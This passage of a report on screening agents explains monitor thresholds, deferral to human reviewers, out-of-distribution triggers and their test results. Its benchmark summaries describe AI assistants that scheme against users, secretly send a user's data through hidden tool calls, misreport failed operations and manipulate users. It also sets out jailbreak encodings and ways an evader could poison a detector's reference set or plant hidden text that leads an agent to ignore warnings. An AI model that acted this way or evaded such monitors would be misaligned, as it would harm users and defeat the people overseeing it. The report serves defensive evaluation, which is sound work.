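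The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of harmless document either. If applicants start sending résumés in a language that the calibration set lacks, those résumés aren't exchangeable with it, and the trigger may refer nearly all of them. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that statisticians have extended conformal p-values to cases where the mix of inputs has shifted. But the operator would have to know or estimate the shift, which is hard for a type of document that has just appeared.

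Evasive documents in the calibration set cause a different problem, because they can make the trigger miss new evasions. If 20 of the 999 documents were evasions and had the highest scores, a new evasion of the same kind would be equally likely to rank anywhere in the top 21. The rule refers a document only if it ranks in the top ten, so the trigger would catch about half of these new evasions.

### One threshold for a running monitor

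*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model's output as it is generated. A separate model, the verifier, gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. The alarm can stop the model or trigger a check by a stronger verifier or a human reviewer.

To set λ, the researchers use calibration outputs that people or software have already labelled safe or unsafe. If k of the n safe outputs would set off an alarm, λ is acceptable when

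(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. They choose the largest acceptable λ, since a higher threshold catches more. With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9, the same as for the conformal p-value. One alarm anywhere in a safe output counts as a false alarm for the whole output, so long outputs don't break the limit by having more steps. The researchers also tested a stricter version that limits the false alarm rate with high probability, as Bates and colleagues recommend, at the price of a lower λ.

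They compared both versions with the e-valuator, a more complicated method that learns a separate statistical model for each step. One test used step-by-step solutions to math problems, where wrong answers counted as unsafe outputs. Both simple versions kept false alarms within their limits. One form of the e-valuator caught more wrong answers when the limit was strict, but its false alarms exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on solutions from one of the two models. The simple versions also raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution.

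The tests on harmful conversations are more relevant to screening. False alarms stayed within the limits on both datasets, but recall differed greatly. On FineHarm, the verifier came from a model trained on that dataset's own training examples, and recall was close to 100%. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, the researchers used Llama Guard, a general guard model, and recall stayed below 80%. In the mathematical test, they also replaced the verifier with the generating model's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no extra computation. With false alarms limited to about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%. In all these cases, the threshold limited false alarms as designed, but recall depended on the score it was applied to.

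Schirmer and colleagues can also reverse the method to limit misses. They count how many labelled unsafe examples the monitor would clear and choose the smallest λ that keeps this number low enough. With 99 unsafe examples and a limit of 5%, the monitor could clear at most 4. This worked in the mathematical test, but a low miss rate came with a high false alarm rate.

An operator could use synthetic evasion documents as the unsafe examples. This is a useful way to choose a threshold, although the limit, like a clean test result, would apply to those documents and not necessarily to real evasions.

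### Learning when to defer

A fixed cost of review treats all referrals alike, but a reviewer may be better than the agent at some documents and worse at others. Learning to defer is a method that trains a model to take this into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best policy is to defer when

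highest class probability ≤ probability that the reviewer is right about this document

An agent that is 90% sure should defer to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time on such documents. If the agent is 70% sure and the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the agent should decide. The operator can add a penalty for each review, so that the agent defers only when the reviewer is more likely to be right by a set margin.

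To train this, Mozannar and Sontag give the model an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. For a training document with true label y and reviewer's decision m, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log q_y − 1[m = y] × log q_defer

q_y and q_defer are the probabilities that the model gives to the true label and to "defer", and 1[m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The model always gains from raising the probability of the true label, but it gains from deferring only on documents that the reviewer judged correctly.

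A simpler approach is to train the agent alone, train another model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare the two models' confidence. In 200 simulations with very simple models, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. Joint training can sacrifice the agent's accuracy on documents that the reviewer handles well to improve it on the rest. The advantage was only 0.5 points (92.9% against 92.4%) on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English.

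Referrals can also widen the gap in false positives between groups. On the tweets, the classifier alone had a false positive rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. When the simpler approach combined the classifier with a reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap grew to 45 points. Joint training didn't clearly reduce the gap. An operator who adds referrals should therefore measure false positives by group for the whole system, even if the agent and the reviewers have each passed such a test.

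The version of the rule that treats all errors as equally bad is unsuitable for most screening because violations are rare. If an agent is 99.5% sure that a document is harmless and the reviewer is right 98% of the time, the rule leaves the decision to the agent. But if missing a violation is as bad as having to do 1,000 reviews, the document should go to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows errors to be weighted differently, but the operator has to set the weights.

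Learning to defer also requires training documents that reviewers have judged and whose true labels are known. The agent can learn that reviewers are good at spotting forged invoices only if its training data includes some that they have judged. On an unfamiliar document, the "defer" output is as unreliable as the agent's other outputs, so an OOD trigger is still needed. Synthetic evasion documents could supply some of the missing training examples.

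### A month of documents

Suppose 100,000 documents arrive in a month and 100 of them are evasive. If the agent has a 1% false positive rate and 40% recall, it refers 40 of the evasive documents and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

The operator then adds an OOD trigger, which raises recall to 46%. But 2% of the harmless documents, or 1,998, are of an unfamiliar type, and the system now refers 98% of those. It still refers 1% of the other harmless documents. The last column shows what might happen if the operator added examples of the unfamiliar type to the reference set and the system then referred only 7.6% of those documents.

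| | Agent alone | With OOD trigger | After updating the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasions referred | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Harmless documents referred | 999 | 2,937 | 1,131 |
| Total referrals | 1,039 | 2,983 | 1,177 |
| Evasions cleared | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Reviews per evasion referred | 26 | 65 | 26 |

The rates are assumptions, but they are close to what Feng and colleagues measured on AI conversations. When they added two OOD detectors to a guard model, average recall across seven kinds of unfamiliar violation rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but the combination flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations in Swahili. The 7.6% comes from their version with one OOD detector and an updated reference set, which still had 44.8% recall on the violations.

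The trigger adds 1,944 reviews and catches six more evasions, or one for every 324 extra reviews. This is clearly worth doing if avoiding a miss justifies 1,000 reviews, but not if it justifies only 200. It also depends on prevalence, because with only 10 evasions a month, each extra catch would take about 3,200 reviews, too many even if avoiding a miss justifies 1,000.

If the operator instead reviewed 1,944 cleared documents chosen at random, they would find about one evasion, so the trigger does about five times better than chance. Lowering the threshold on the agent's own score might work better or worse than the trigger, which the operator can check by testing both at the same number of referrals.

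Updating the reference set takes the least effort of the improvements in the table. It removes about 1,800 reviews a month, provided that evaders don't start to imitate the new type of document and a human has first checked that it is harmless.

### Mandatory and advisory triggers

A mandatory trigger sends every document above the threshold to a human, whatever the agent concludes. An advisory trigger attaches a warning and lets the agent or a member of staff decide whether the document needs a review. Few experiments seem to compare the two directly, so the choice rests mostly on reasoning about the trigger's purpose.

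In the example, the agent would have cleared all six of the extra evasions. If it may dismiss a warning whenever it is confident, it could easily dismiss the warnings about those six. A document could also contain hidden text that persuades the agent to ignore warnings, and an agent already misled by such text about the violation would find it hard to resist. The trigger should therefore usually be mandatory. Ordinary software should compare the score with the threshold, and the agent should be unable to override the result.

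The argument for an advisory trigger, which warns the agent instead of requiring human review, rests on the 1,958 harmless documents of an unfamiliar type. A capable agent would probably recognize many of them as harmless, and a warning might be enough to make it read them more carefully. However, the operator can remove most of these referrals by updating the reference set, which leaves the decision with a person. An advisory trigger makes more sense when a missed evasion document would do little harm, or for scores just below the mandatory threshold.

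A system can also be partly advisory without anyone intending it. Feng and colleagues add the two scores together:

combined score = guard model's score + λ × OOD score

Here the weight λ was set as high as possible without losing recall on familiar violations. A very high confidence score from the guard model that a document is safe can then cancel out a high OOD score. An operator who wants the trigger to be strictly mandatory should give each score its own threshold. The two false referral rates can add up, so a limit of 0.5% on each keeps the total for familiar documents within 1%.

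Staff can also undermine a mandatory trigger, for example if a manager can clear the queue with one click. Anyone who releases a referred document without a review should have to record a reason.

### When the queue is full

Suppose the reviewers in the example can handle 1,500 documents a month. That is enough for the agent's own 1,039 referrals, but the OOD trigger raises the total to 2,983. If reviewers take documents in order of arrival and the system clears the rest, they will see about 23 of the 46 evasions, compared with 40 without the trigger.

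Reviewing the agent's own referrals first would avoid this. Reviewers would see all 40 of those evasions and have time for 461 of the trigger's extra referrals, which would contain one or two more evasions.

One way to plan for limited capacity is to cap the share of documents that the system may refer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises the harm from errors while keeping referrals below a set rate, which would be 1.5% here. But reviewers can still receive more documents on some days than the monthly average suggests. In the simplest queueing model, where documents arrive at random and review times vary, reviewers who are busy 80% of the time have an average of four documents waiting or under review. At 95% the average is 19, and at 99% it is 99.

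Large platforms have to deal with this constantly. Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, treat Facebook's review system, with its thousands of reviewers, as a queueing problem. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time when few posts arrive and cause long delays when many do. They propose to admit a post to the queue only if

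β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

r is the expected harm per period from leaving the post to the AI's best decision, ℓ is the number of periods for which the post matters, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a weight that the operator sets. If the left side comes to 12, the post joins the queue when there are 12 or fewer ahead of it. As the queue grows, only posts with more at stake get in. This is the cost rule with a price of review that rises when reviewers are busy. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue, although the model assumes that reviewers always find the right answer.

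Lykouris and Weng also give a reason to keep some reviews for unfamiliar documents when time is short. A review settles the case and provides a label that can improve later decisions. Their method therefore prioritizes posts of a type that the AI can't yet assess well, but allows only one such post in the priority queue at a time. In the example above, a few dozen reviews of the unfamiliar type might be enough to justify adding that type to the reference set, which would save about 1,800 reviews a month.

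The rule leaves the AI to decide about any post that isn't admitted to human review, which is risky for a screening agent. If the agent automatically clears documents when the review queue is full, an evader can fill the queue with hundreds of odd but harmless documents and then submit the evasive one. Automatically rejecting them would be unfair to applicants who write in an unusual language or apply in a busy week.

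A better default is to hold a referred document until someone has read it. A résumé can often wait until the vacancy closes, and a payment can wait a few days. The operator should set a maximum wait for each kind of document and bring in more reviewers before waits reach that limit. If there still aren't enough reviewers, the operator can raise the threshold for referrals where a miss would do the least harm. The operator should also list any documents the system clears without the review they were due, so that reviewers can later check a random sample and find out what was missed because of the shortage.

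## Do unfamiliarity triggers catch what the agent misses?

Unfamiliarity triggers catch some of what the agent misses. In published tests, out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors found a good share of the violations that were unusual in form, such as encoded requests and role-playing scripts, but almost none of those that resembled ordinary work. The tests used prompts and conversations with AI assistants, so an operator who screens résumés or ledgers can't assume the same detection rates.

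### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

To test a trigger, researchers need violations unlike anything the agent has learned from. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset that excludes seven kinds of failure by an AI assistant. They call their benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The training data consists of 533,620 general examples of following instructions and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. For the labelled part, the researchers took prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer them with a chosen level of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each answer was. The guard models and detectors could use only this data and a pretrained model. The seven missing kinds of failure were:

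- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations): the user gets a harmful answer by disguising the request, for example by encoding it.
- **Missing tools** (1,458): the assistant uses a tool that doesn't exist, or claims that a failed operation succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls** (1,488): the user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant also secretly emails the user's profile to someone.
- **Insecure code** (1,998): the assistant writes code with a security hole.
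- **Scheming** (1,006): the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203): the assistant flatters the user extravagantly.
- **Controlling** (1,499): the assistant's advice subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour.

In the last three, the prompts are of a familiar kind and only the assistant's reply is new.

The researchers had a judge model check samples of the data for each kind of failure. It found the right failure in at least 92% of each test sample, and mostly in under 2% of the training samples, with a high of 7.8% for controlling advice. The researchers attribute most of the training matches to judge errors. They also checked that the test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing long or complicated text.

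They set every threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations, then measured recall on each kind of failure. They combined a guard model with a detector using the weighted sum from the previous section. They chose its weight without using the unfamiliar failures, since an operator wouldn't have examples of them.

### What the detectors added

These are the results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters:

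| Recall at 1% false positives | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar violations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
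| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

With both detectors, the published average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar violations as an eighth test set. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger than the published one, but the system still misses three in five unfamiliar violations. The earlier example of a month with 100 evasive documents used the published averages. With the seven-kind averages, the agent would refer 31 of those documents on its own and 39 with the trigger.

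Jailbreaks account for over 40% of the improvement, and scheming, sycophancy and controlling advice account for nearly all the rest. On average, adding both detectors did not improve results for insecure code or the two kinds of deceptive tool use.

With Gemma 2 9B, the best method caught only 1.8% of the 1,998 insecure-code conversations, or about 36. Choosing 1% of conversations at random would have caught about 20. The guard model alone caught none, so it must have rated insecure code as safer than some of the harmless conversations. Other pretrained models did little better, with a maximum of 3.7%. For hidden tool calls, the best method asked a model to rate each conversation against written principles. It caught 14.7% but did badly on most other failures.

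An operator could also catch more by loosening the guard model's threshold. At a 2% false positive rate, the guard model alone caught a published average of 44.1%, nearly as much as with both detectors at 1%. Which option takes fewer reviews depends on how many harmless documents are of an unfamiliar type. In the monthly example, the system with the trigger referred 2.9% of harmless documents before the operator updated the reference set and 1.1% afterwards, so it would take fewer reviews than the looser threshold only after the update.

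An operator who can afford a 2% rate may do best with both. At that setting, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance reached 56.3%, 12 points more than the guard model alone. At 0.5%, no detector added more than 2.3 points. (Two of the paper's tables disagree by up to 1.7 points about the results at 1%, so small differences mean little.)

### Larger models and more varied training

Two obvious alternatives to a trigger are a larger guard model and broader training data. Feng and colleagues tested both.

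Among the open Qwen2.5 models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% for a model about 20 times larger without detectors. The paper presents this as a main finding, but the Gemma models show the reverse. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters and both detectors, averaged 34.8%, while the largest, with 27 billion and no detectors, averaged 40.4%. The researchers suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. Better training would presumably have increased its lead.

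A trigger is therefore an unreliable substitute for a better agent. But it improved the average for all six models, by 0.4 to 7.5 points, so an operator with a large guard model may still benefit from adding a trigger.

To test broader training, the researchers added some of the seven failures to the training data and measured recall on those still missing. Some failures resemble each other, so training on one can improve recall on another even if variety itself has no effect. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared a group of six guard models, each trained on one extra kind of failure, with a single guard model trained on all six. The group counts as flagging a conversation if any member flags it. The last column below repeats the results for the original guard model with both detectors.

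| Recall, Gemma 2 9B | Original guard | Any of six guards, one extra kind each | One guard, six extra kinds | Original guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
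| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

If variety itself helped, the single guard model should beat the group. It clearly did for hidden tool calls and scheming, but not for the other five. Only scheming improved consistently across all six pretrained models. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety a little, because each member of the group is allowed 1% false positives, so the group as a whole could exceed 1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

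Even so, the added training data raised average recall more than the detectors did. Much of that advantage came from the two kinds of deceptive tool use, which are similar to each other. An operator who can retrain the agent should probably start by adding violations from as many families as possible to the training data, while holding out others for testing. The detectors did slightly better on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling advice, so they may still help after retraining, although the researchers didn't test the two together.

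### Harmless documents that look strange

A trigger's main drawback is that it flags people whose documents are harmless but unusual. The guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Perplexity flagged only 10.9%, and its recall on the seven unfamiliar failures was only about two points lower. Adding a model's stated certainty to the guard model raised recall by less than three points but flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. An operator who receives documents in many languages might reasonably prefer perplexity or stated certainty, even though Mahalanobis distance catches more.

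The researchers lowered the false referral rate for Swahili to 7.6% by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set. At that rate, a Swahili speaker would still be over seven times as likely to face a false referral as someone writing in familiar English.

The same could happen to applicants who write in a second language or whose careers don't fit the usual headings. It could happen every month to a small supplier with home-made invoices. For these people, a mandatory trigger in effect means that a human must always check their documents. The burden is small if the check is quick and fair, but larger if reviewers treat a referral as a sign of guilt or can't read the language.

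Constant review can also make a group look less honest than it is. Suppose 1% of résumés from every group contain a minor violation that the agent never notices. If reviewers read every résumé from one group and hardly any from another, they will find nearly all the violations in the first group and almost none in the second. Someone who looked only at the number of violations found could conclude that the first group cheats more, and might retrain the agent on those findings.

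Updating the reference set also helps common types of document more than rare ones. An employer that gets three applications a year in some language would need almost seven years to collect 20 examples. The operator could write or translate examples instead, as Feng and colleagues did. It should measure how often the trigger refers harmless documents from each group, because the overall rate can be 1% while the rate for a small group is 98%.

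### Getting a document type accepted as ordinary

An evader can exploit the same repair by sending harmless documents in an unusual format, waiting for reviewers to clear them and for the operator to add them to the reference set, and then sending a violation in that format. This may not take many documents, since 20 were enough to make Swahili look mostly ordinary.

A simplified calculation suggests why so few can be enough. Suppose *k* of the *N* documents in the reference set share an extreme feature that the others lack. These documents increase the measured spread of that feature, and Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread. The feature can therefore add only about *N*/*k* to the squared distance of another document like them, however extreme it is.

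Take a reference set of 40,000 documents and a new document that would otherwise have a distance of 75, which is typical of the distances Feng and colleagues measured:

| Reference documents with the unusual feature | Most the feature can add to the squared distance | Largest distance of the new document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | √(75² + 40,000) = 214 |
| 20 | 2,000 | √(75² + 2,000) = 87 |
| 200 | 200 | √(75² + 200) = 76 |

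With 20 examples, the new document is already within the normal range of 50 to 100. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the new document contains a violation, so harmful documents of that type also become harder to detect.

An operator can reduce the risk by taking new reference documents from many unrelated senders, so that no single person can supply all 20. Before adding them, the operator should also test the agent on synthetic evasion documents of the new type, because once the trigger stops flagging that type as unfamiliar, the agent will have to catch most violations in it on its own.

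### Higher scores on attacks against chatbots

Two other studies report much better results. In one, Ganguly and colleagues tested Trust the Typical (T3), their method that scores a text by its position among acceptable reference texts. The test covered six collections of toxic and hateful writing, with up to 10,000 harmful texts from each. The stronger of T3's two versions had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a harmful text above a harmless one) of between 96% and 99%.

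The paper describes its other main measure as the share of harmless texts that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. The results better fit the share of harmful texts that the detector misses when it flags 5% of the harmless ones. For instance, one result is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts in the test but no whole number of the 250 harmless prompts.

Lower is better on either reading. T3 scored 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts. The paper calls this a 37-fold improvement over the best competitor, meaning the guard model DuoGuard, which scored 75.2%. But Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, scored 51.7% on the same collection and slightly beat T3 on another. T3's results also depend heavily on the model that converts text into numbers. In a repeat with a larger model, T3's OffensEval score rose to between 31% and 41%.

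Attacks and harmful requests were harder for T3 than toxic writing:

| AUROC | T3, better version | Best guard model or moderation service | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 97% | 89% | 27% |
| JailbreakBench | 86% | 84% | 54% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 83% | 88% | 22% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 89% | 41% |
| BeaverTails | 73% | 85% | 25% |
| XSTest | 68% | 84% | 23% |

T3 did this without any harmful examples, which is impressive. But an operator who already has a good guard model needs to know how many more violations T3 would catch, and the paper doesn't measure that.

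The harmful and harmless texts also came from different collections. T3 had an AUROC of 99.8% on violations of human-resources policy, but its reference set contained general instructions. A detector that flagged everything about human resources, harmful or not, would probably have scored about as well. T3 also had an AUROC of about 98% on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the paper doesn't report how often it flagged harmless prompts in each language, which would be useful to know given the Swahili result.

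Another concern is that T3 compares each new text with the others in its batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two features that do this, the error measure rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. Harmful texts from one benchmark are often similar. When a batch contains many of them, each one is easier to spot because its nearest neighbours in the batch are other harmful texts, with few reference texts among them. A single evasive résumé in a batch of ordinary ones would have no such neighbours, so an operator should expect error rates closer to the 21% to 35% range.

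The other study, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), began with a customer-service assistant at the toll-road company Transurban. The researchers first gave LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, 100 plain unsafe prompts, and it blocked 72% of them. They then disguised the prompts with three known jailbreak techniques. The model blocked 50% of those disguised with a role-playing template, 20% of those embedded in computer code, and 12% of those in Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits.

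They then built a guard model from GPT-2, a small language model, using 19,138 safe and unsafe prompts of under 100 characters. To help it detect unfamiliar prompts, they also trained it on 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection. The detectors in MOOD did not have this help, because they were trained only on a dataset that excluded jailbreaks.

The test used 1,050 jailbreak prompts, 105 for each of ten techniques, and 954 ordinary prompts. Of the ordinary prompts, 640 were plainly unsafe, because the detector was meant to flag unfamiliar forms, not harmful content. The researchers compared four scores: Mahalanobis distance, disagreement within an ensemble, an energy score calculated from the classifier's raw outputs, and a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under two models. They tried thresholds for each score at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the training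 scores.

Mahalanobis distance with a threshold at the 99th percentile did best. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. A 99th-percentile threshold should flag only 1% of them, so the researchers probably set it too low by calculating it from the training prompts instead of new ones. The 96.8% figure depends on more than half the test prompts being jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 3% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

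AdaptiveGuard responds to an unfamiliar prompt by retraining the guard model, with no human review. In the tests, it typically needed only two updates to reach its best recall on a new technique, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. But all the prompts in the updates were jailbreaks, and the tests included no harmless unfamiliar prompts, so a guard model that had learned to block anything unfamiliar would have scored just as well. An operator who copies this approach should have a person label each unfamiliar document before the agent learns from it.

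### From prompts to documents

Jailbreak prompts are an easy test for an unfamiliarity trigger. Many work by putting a request in a form that the model's safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher, a rare language or a long fictional scenario, and that unusual form also makes them easier to detect. In AdaptiveGuard's test, many jailbreaks could have stood out by length alone, because the ordinary training prompts were so short.

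Documents that contain violations often look normal. An invented job on a résumé can have the same wording as a real one, and a fraudulent invoice can follow the supplier's usual template. MOOD's results show a similar pattern. With both detectors, recall rose most on jailbreaks and hardly changed on deceptive tool use or insecure code. In the insecure code examples, the assistant gives a normal-looking answer to a normal request, and the violation may be in a single line.

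Documents are also usually longer than prompts, which makes a single suspicious sentence harder to detect. None of these studies tested scoring documents passage by passage.

An operator that screens only invoices has a much more uniform reference set than a chatbot whose users may ask about anything, so smaller departures stand out. An unfamiliarity trigger might therefore catch an odd payment term that would go unnoticed among general conversations. The trigger should work best on standard forms and worst on free text such as cover letters, but an operator would have to check this on its own documents.

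### Evasion that looks routine

The main limit of an unfamiliarity trigger is that it detects unfamiliar cases rather than violations, so it does not refer violations that look routine.

Feng and colleagues' plot of activations from their largest Qwen guard model shows how this happens. The sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line from safe to unsafe as the familiar ones. Because their activations resembled familiar ones, Mahalanobis distance improved recall on them by a small proportion. Deceptive tool use and insecure code lay far from the line, and their recall rose by a much larger proportion.

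But the proportions are misleading, because recall on these failures started near zero. It rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools. Recall on sycophancy rose from 55.7% to 62.2%, a larger gain in percentage points. The combined system therefore missed more than 96% of even the failures that looked clearly separate on the plot. Separate thresholds for the two scores might have caught more, because the guard model's confidence could not then have cancelled out a high OOD score.

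Activations can also lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. An agent trained to find wrong totals and missing signatures on invoices doesn't need to represent whether the supplier exists. An invoice from an invented supplier could then produce almost the same activations as a genuine one, and lowering the threshold would send both to human reviewers.

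The results for Mahalanobis distance in the table of harmful requests are even worse. An AUROC below 50% means that harmful prompts tended to look more ordinary than harmless ones. On MaliciousInstruct it was 22%, so a random harmless prompt would look stranger than a random harmful one 78% of the time. A reviewer who started with the strangest prompts would reach most of the harmful ones last. The harmful prompts may have looked more ordinary because direct requests are short, conventional instructions, while the harmless prompts covered a much wider range.

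### What looking routine costs an evader

A defender of triggers can reply that an evader who has to look routine has fewer options. They can't use a cipher or strange wording, and may have to give up some of what they wanted. We can define the cost to the evader as

cost = max V(x) over documents that pass the agent − max V(x) over documents that pass both the agent and the trigger

Here V(x) is what the evader gains from document x.

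Suppose an employee wants to steal £50,000 with a false invoice. If invoices from similar suppliers are always below £5,000, the employee may have to split the theft across at least ten invoices to avoid the trigger. If the agent or an auditor has a separate 10% chance of noticing each one, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The trigger has reduced the expected theft without referring a document. Its recall on a fixed test set wouldn't show this benefit.

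Avoiding unusual wording can also lead an evader to commit violations that are familiar to the agent. MOOD's guard model caught 90.8% of familiar violations and 31.3% of unfamiliar ones, so a trigger that made evaders use familiar methods could help a great deal. But an evader can instead imitate familiar harmless documents, which leaves little for either the agent or the trigger to detect. A trigger that checked only the text would have barely hindered the applicants who hid ordinary lists of skills in their résumés.

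None of the three studies measures how much the trigger hinders evasion. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to hide the same violations from the agent alone and then from the agent and trigger together, and comparing how often they succeed, how much they gain and how long it takes. In MOOD and AdaptiveGuard, nobody rewrote the violations to get past the detectors.

The closest evidence is T3's test on HILL, a jailbreak technique that rewrites a harmful request as an innocent-looking question from a student. With 1,250 general prompts as its reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 98% and apparently missed only 2 of the 46 HILL prompts at a 5% false positive rate. Ganguly and colleagues think the way these prompts express harmful intent makes them atypical.

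But HILL's prompts were designed to fool chatbots and weren't adapted to T3. The 46 prompts also share a style that may be rare in the reference set, so T3 could have been reacting to the student-like phrasing instead of the harmful intent. Testing T3 on sincere study questions in the same style would help show which it was.

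## How reliable is the human review?

A referral only helps if the reviewer makes the right decision. The earlier cost example assumed that the reviewer misses one violation in five. Experiments on people who check a machine's output, or who search for things that are rarely there, suggest that reviewers can miss a much larger share, and that the share depends heavily on what they see and how the operator organises their work.

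### What a reviewer needs

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need to know enough about the system and the consequences of intervening, and they need the power to change the outcome. They also need control over their own actions, which tiredness or threats can take away, and the motivation to do the job properly.

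To judge a case in a screening queue, a reviewer first needs to see the document as it would appear to a person. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute, because an agent that missed a violation will probably leave it out of the summary too. The reviewer also needs the extracted text, with anything that appears only there clearly marked, because a résumé with hidden text looks normal on the page.

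The reviewer should also see which passage caused the referral and why. Highlighting the passage saves a lot of reading in a long contract, but it can mislead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts from detection software made people reading scans miss cancers they had found without the software. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted clause could miss a violation two pages later.

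The time review takes is easy to overlook. At ten minutes each, the 2,983 referrals in the earlier monthly example would take about 500 hours, or the work of three full-time reviewers. If the operator employs only two, they have less than seven minutes for each document.

The reviewer must be able to overrule the agent both to release a document and to stop one, and the two should take similar effort. If releasing a document takes one click and stopping it takes a written report, a busy reviewer has a reason to release it.

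### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

One of the most worrying results comes from a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious each image was. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, inexperienced readers chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so they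 did much better with wrong suggestions but still chose the wrong rating more than half the time.

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold. It corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and reversed a correct judgement in the other 38. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases where the expert was initially wrong, so the rate among experts who were right and then received wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

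The experts in this experiment had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. That may partly explain the lower rate, although the two tasks differ too much to compare directly.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the AI's recommendations carefully. Professional reviewers may therefore do better than participants in the average experiment, if their job rewards careful checking.

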